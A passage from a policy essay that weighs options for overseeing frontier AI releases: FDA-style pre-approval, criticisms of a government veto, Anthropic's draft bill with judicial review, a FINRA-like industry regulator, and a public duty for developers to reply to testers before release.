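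The arrangement also disciplines companies over time. Drug makers earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable firm has to stay on good terms with the regulator. AI developers, which depend on a steady supply of new models, would have a similar incentive. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with fines, which rich technology companies can treat as a yearly cost of doing business.

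Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval regulation is the best policy, and they identify several ways in which AI fits it badly:

- **The product.** A drug is a particular molecule. Developers and their customers can alter a model after release through further training or by connecting it to new tools, and it isn't obvious which changes should count as a new product.
- **The risk.** Toxicologists have long studied liver damage from drugs and can estimate its probability. Nobody has comparable statistics for a catastrophe that has never happened. Testers also look mainly for dangers they can imagine, as financial regulators did before 2008, when their stress tests failed to include a severe enough fall in house prices.
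- **Oversight.** Drug regulators know when a company is running a trial, but a developer can train a model with much less outside notice. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, whereas no regulator watches AI developers on that scale.
- **The border.** A developer could move its work to a country with weaker rules. Large training runs use so much computing power that data centres might help to reveal them, but cheaper methods could make that harder.

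They conclude that the conditions may not exist yet, without ruling them out for the future. American drug regulation started in 1906 with powers over products already on sale, and review before sale followed in the 1930s. European regulators were once more lenient than the FDA, but they became stricter over time instead of drawing it into a race to the bottom. *Certified Safe* (2024) also favours seriously considering approval for frontier AI but sets out steps that should come first.

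Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning slowly is risky because the first severe failure might be hard to recover from. That is the strongest reason to build the system before the tests are perfect.

### The case against a government veto

A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that a licensing agency for AI would be open to capture by industry, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. Its main example was the government's use of export controls against Anthropic that June. The order covered foreign nationals even if they lived in the United States, and Anthropic found it so hard to apply that it shut off the models for everyone. Access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

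Opponents can also point to the FDA's recent record, including its sudden reversal over Moderna's flu vaccine and its rapid turnover of leaders. An AI regulator with a similar record could delay a product for reasons that have little to do with risk. Developers also change models much faster than drug companies change drugs, so a review lasting months would burden them more.

Much of the Cato Institute's complaint, however, is about the absence of rules. It concedes that a formal process like the FDA's, though undesirable, offers due process and some predictability, and it asks Congress to set clear limits. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) similarly reported that in July companies still didn't know exactly how reviews would work or which models they would cover. Both points support a narrow, published law at least as much as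 they support having no veto.

Anthropic's draft bill is one attempt at such a law. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control (The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). To do so, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent threat.

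A judge is a good safeguard against political retaliation. But the threshold would be hard to meet before release, because tests show what a model could do but rarely that a disaster is imminent. The threshold was also proposed by a company that the law would regulate. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would also let the government halt dangerous models.

Another possibility is a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the administration could soon converge on this idea. Such a body might hire experts more easily than a government agency, but it would rely on money and cooperation from the companies it regulates.

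### Publication and a duty to reply

As a middle course, the developer would keep the release decision but have to answer its advisers in public first. The nuclear Safety Board's procedure is a workable model if the deadlines are days instead of months. Testers would make recommendations, as the Board does, and the developer would respond, as the Secretary does. The developer would also have to publish its final reasons before release, though details that could help attackers would stay confidential.

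The question would need careful wording. Daval and Kesselheim want every FDA committee that considers an approval to vote yes or no on it, and members to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. AI testers could likewise say whether the developer should release a specific version with its planned safeguards, and how sure they are. That would prevent the kind of uncertainty that arose over whether Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 applied to the released version.

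California would be a natural place to try a duty to reply. It passed a transparency law for frontier AI in 2025, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The CDC's missing notice suggests that the duty should be set in law rather than guidance, and that a developer should be unable to release a model until it has replied. The developer would still make the final decision.

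The record of fishing quotas suggests that publicity would have only modest effects. A duty to reply would probably work best for products that buyers can refuse. Businesses and public agencies could decline to use an AI model that its testers had opposed, much as hospitals declined aducanumab. The European Commission could also consider the testers' advice and the reply when deciding whether to restrict a model.

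Requiring a written explanation would give little protection where one release is enough to cause the harm, or where a developer publishes a model's files and can't recall them. The argument for a narrow veto is much stronger in those cases. The two measures could be used together, and the published exchanges would give a regulator evidence about which warnings proved right.
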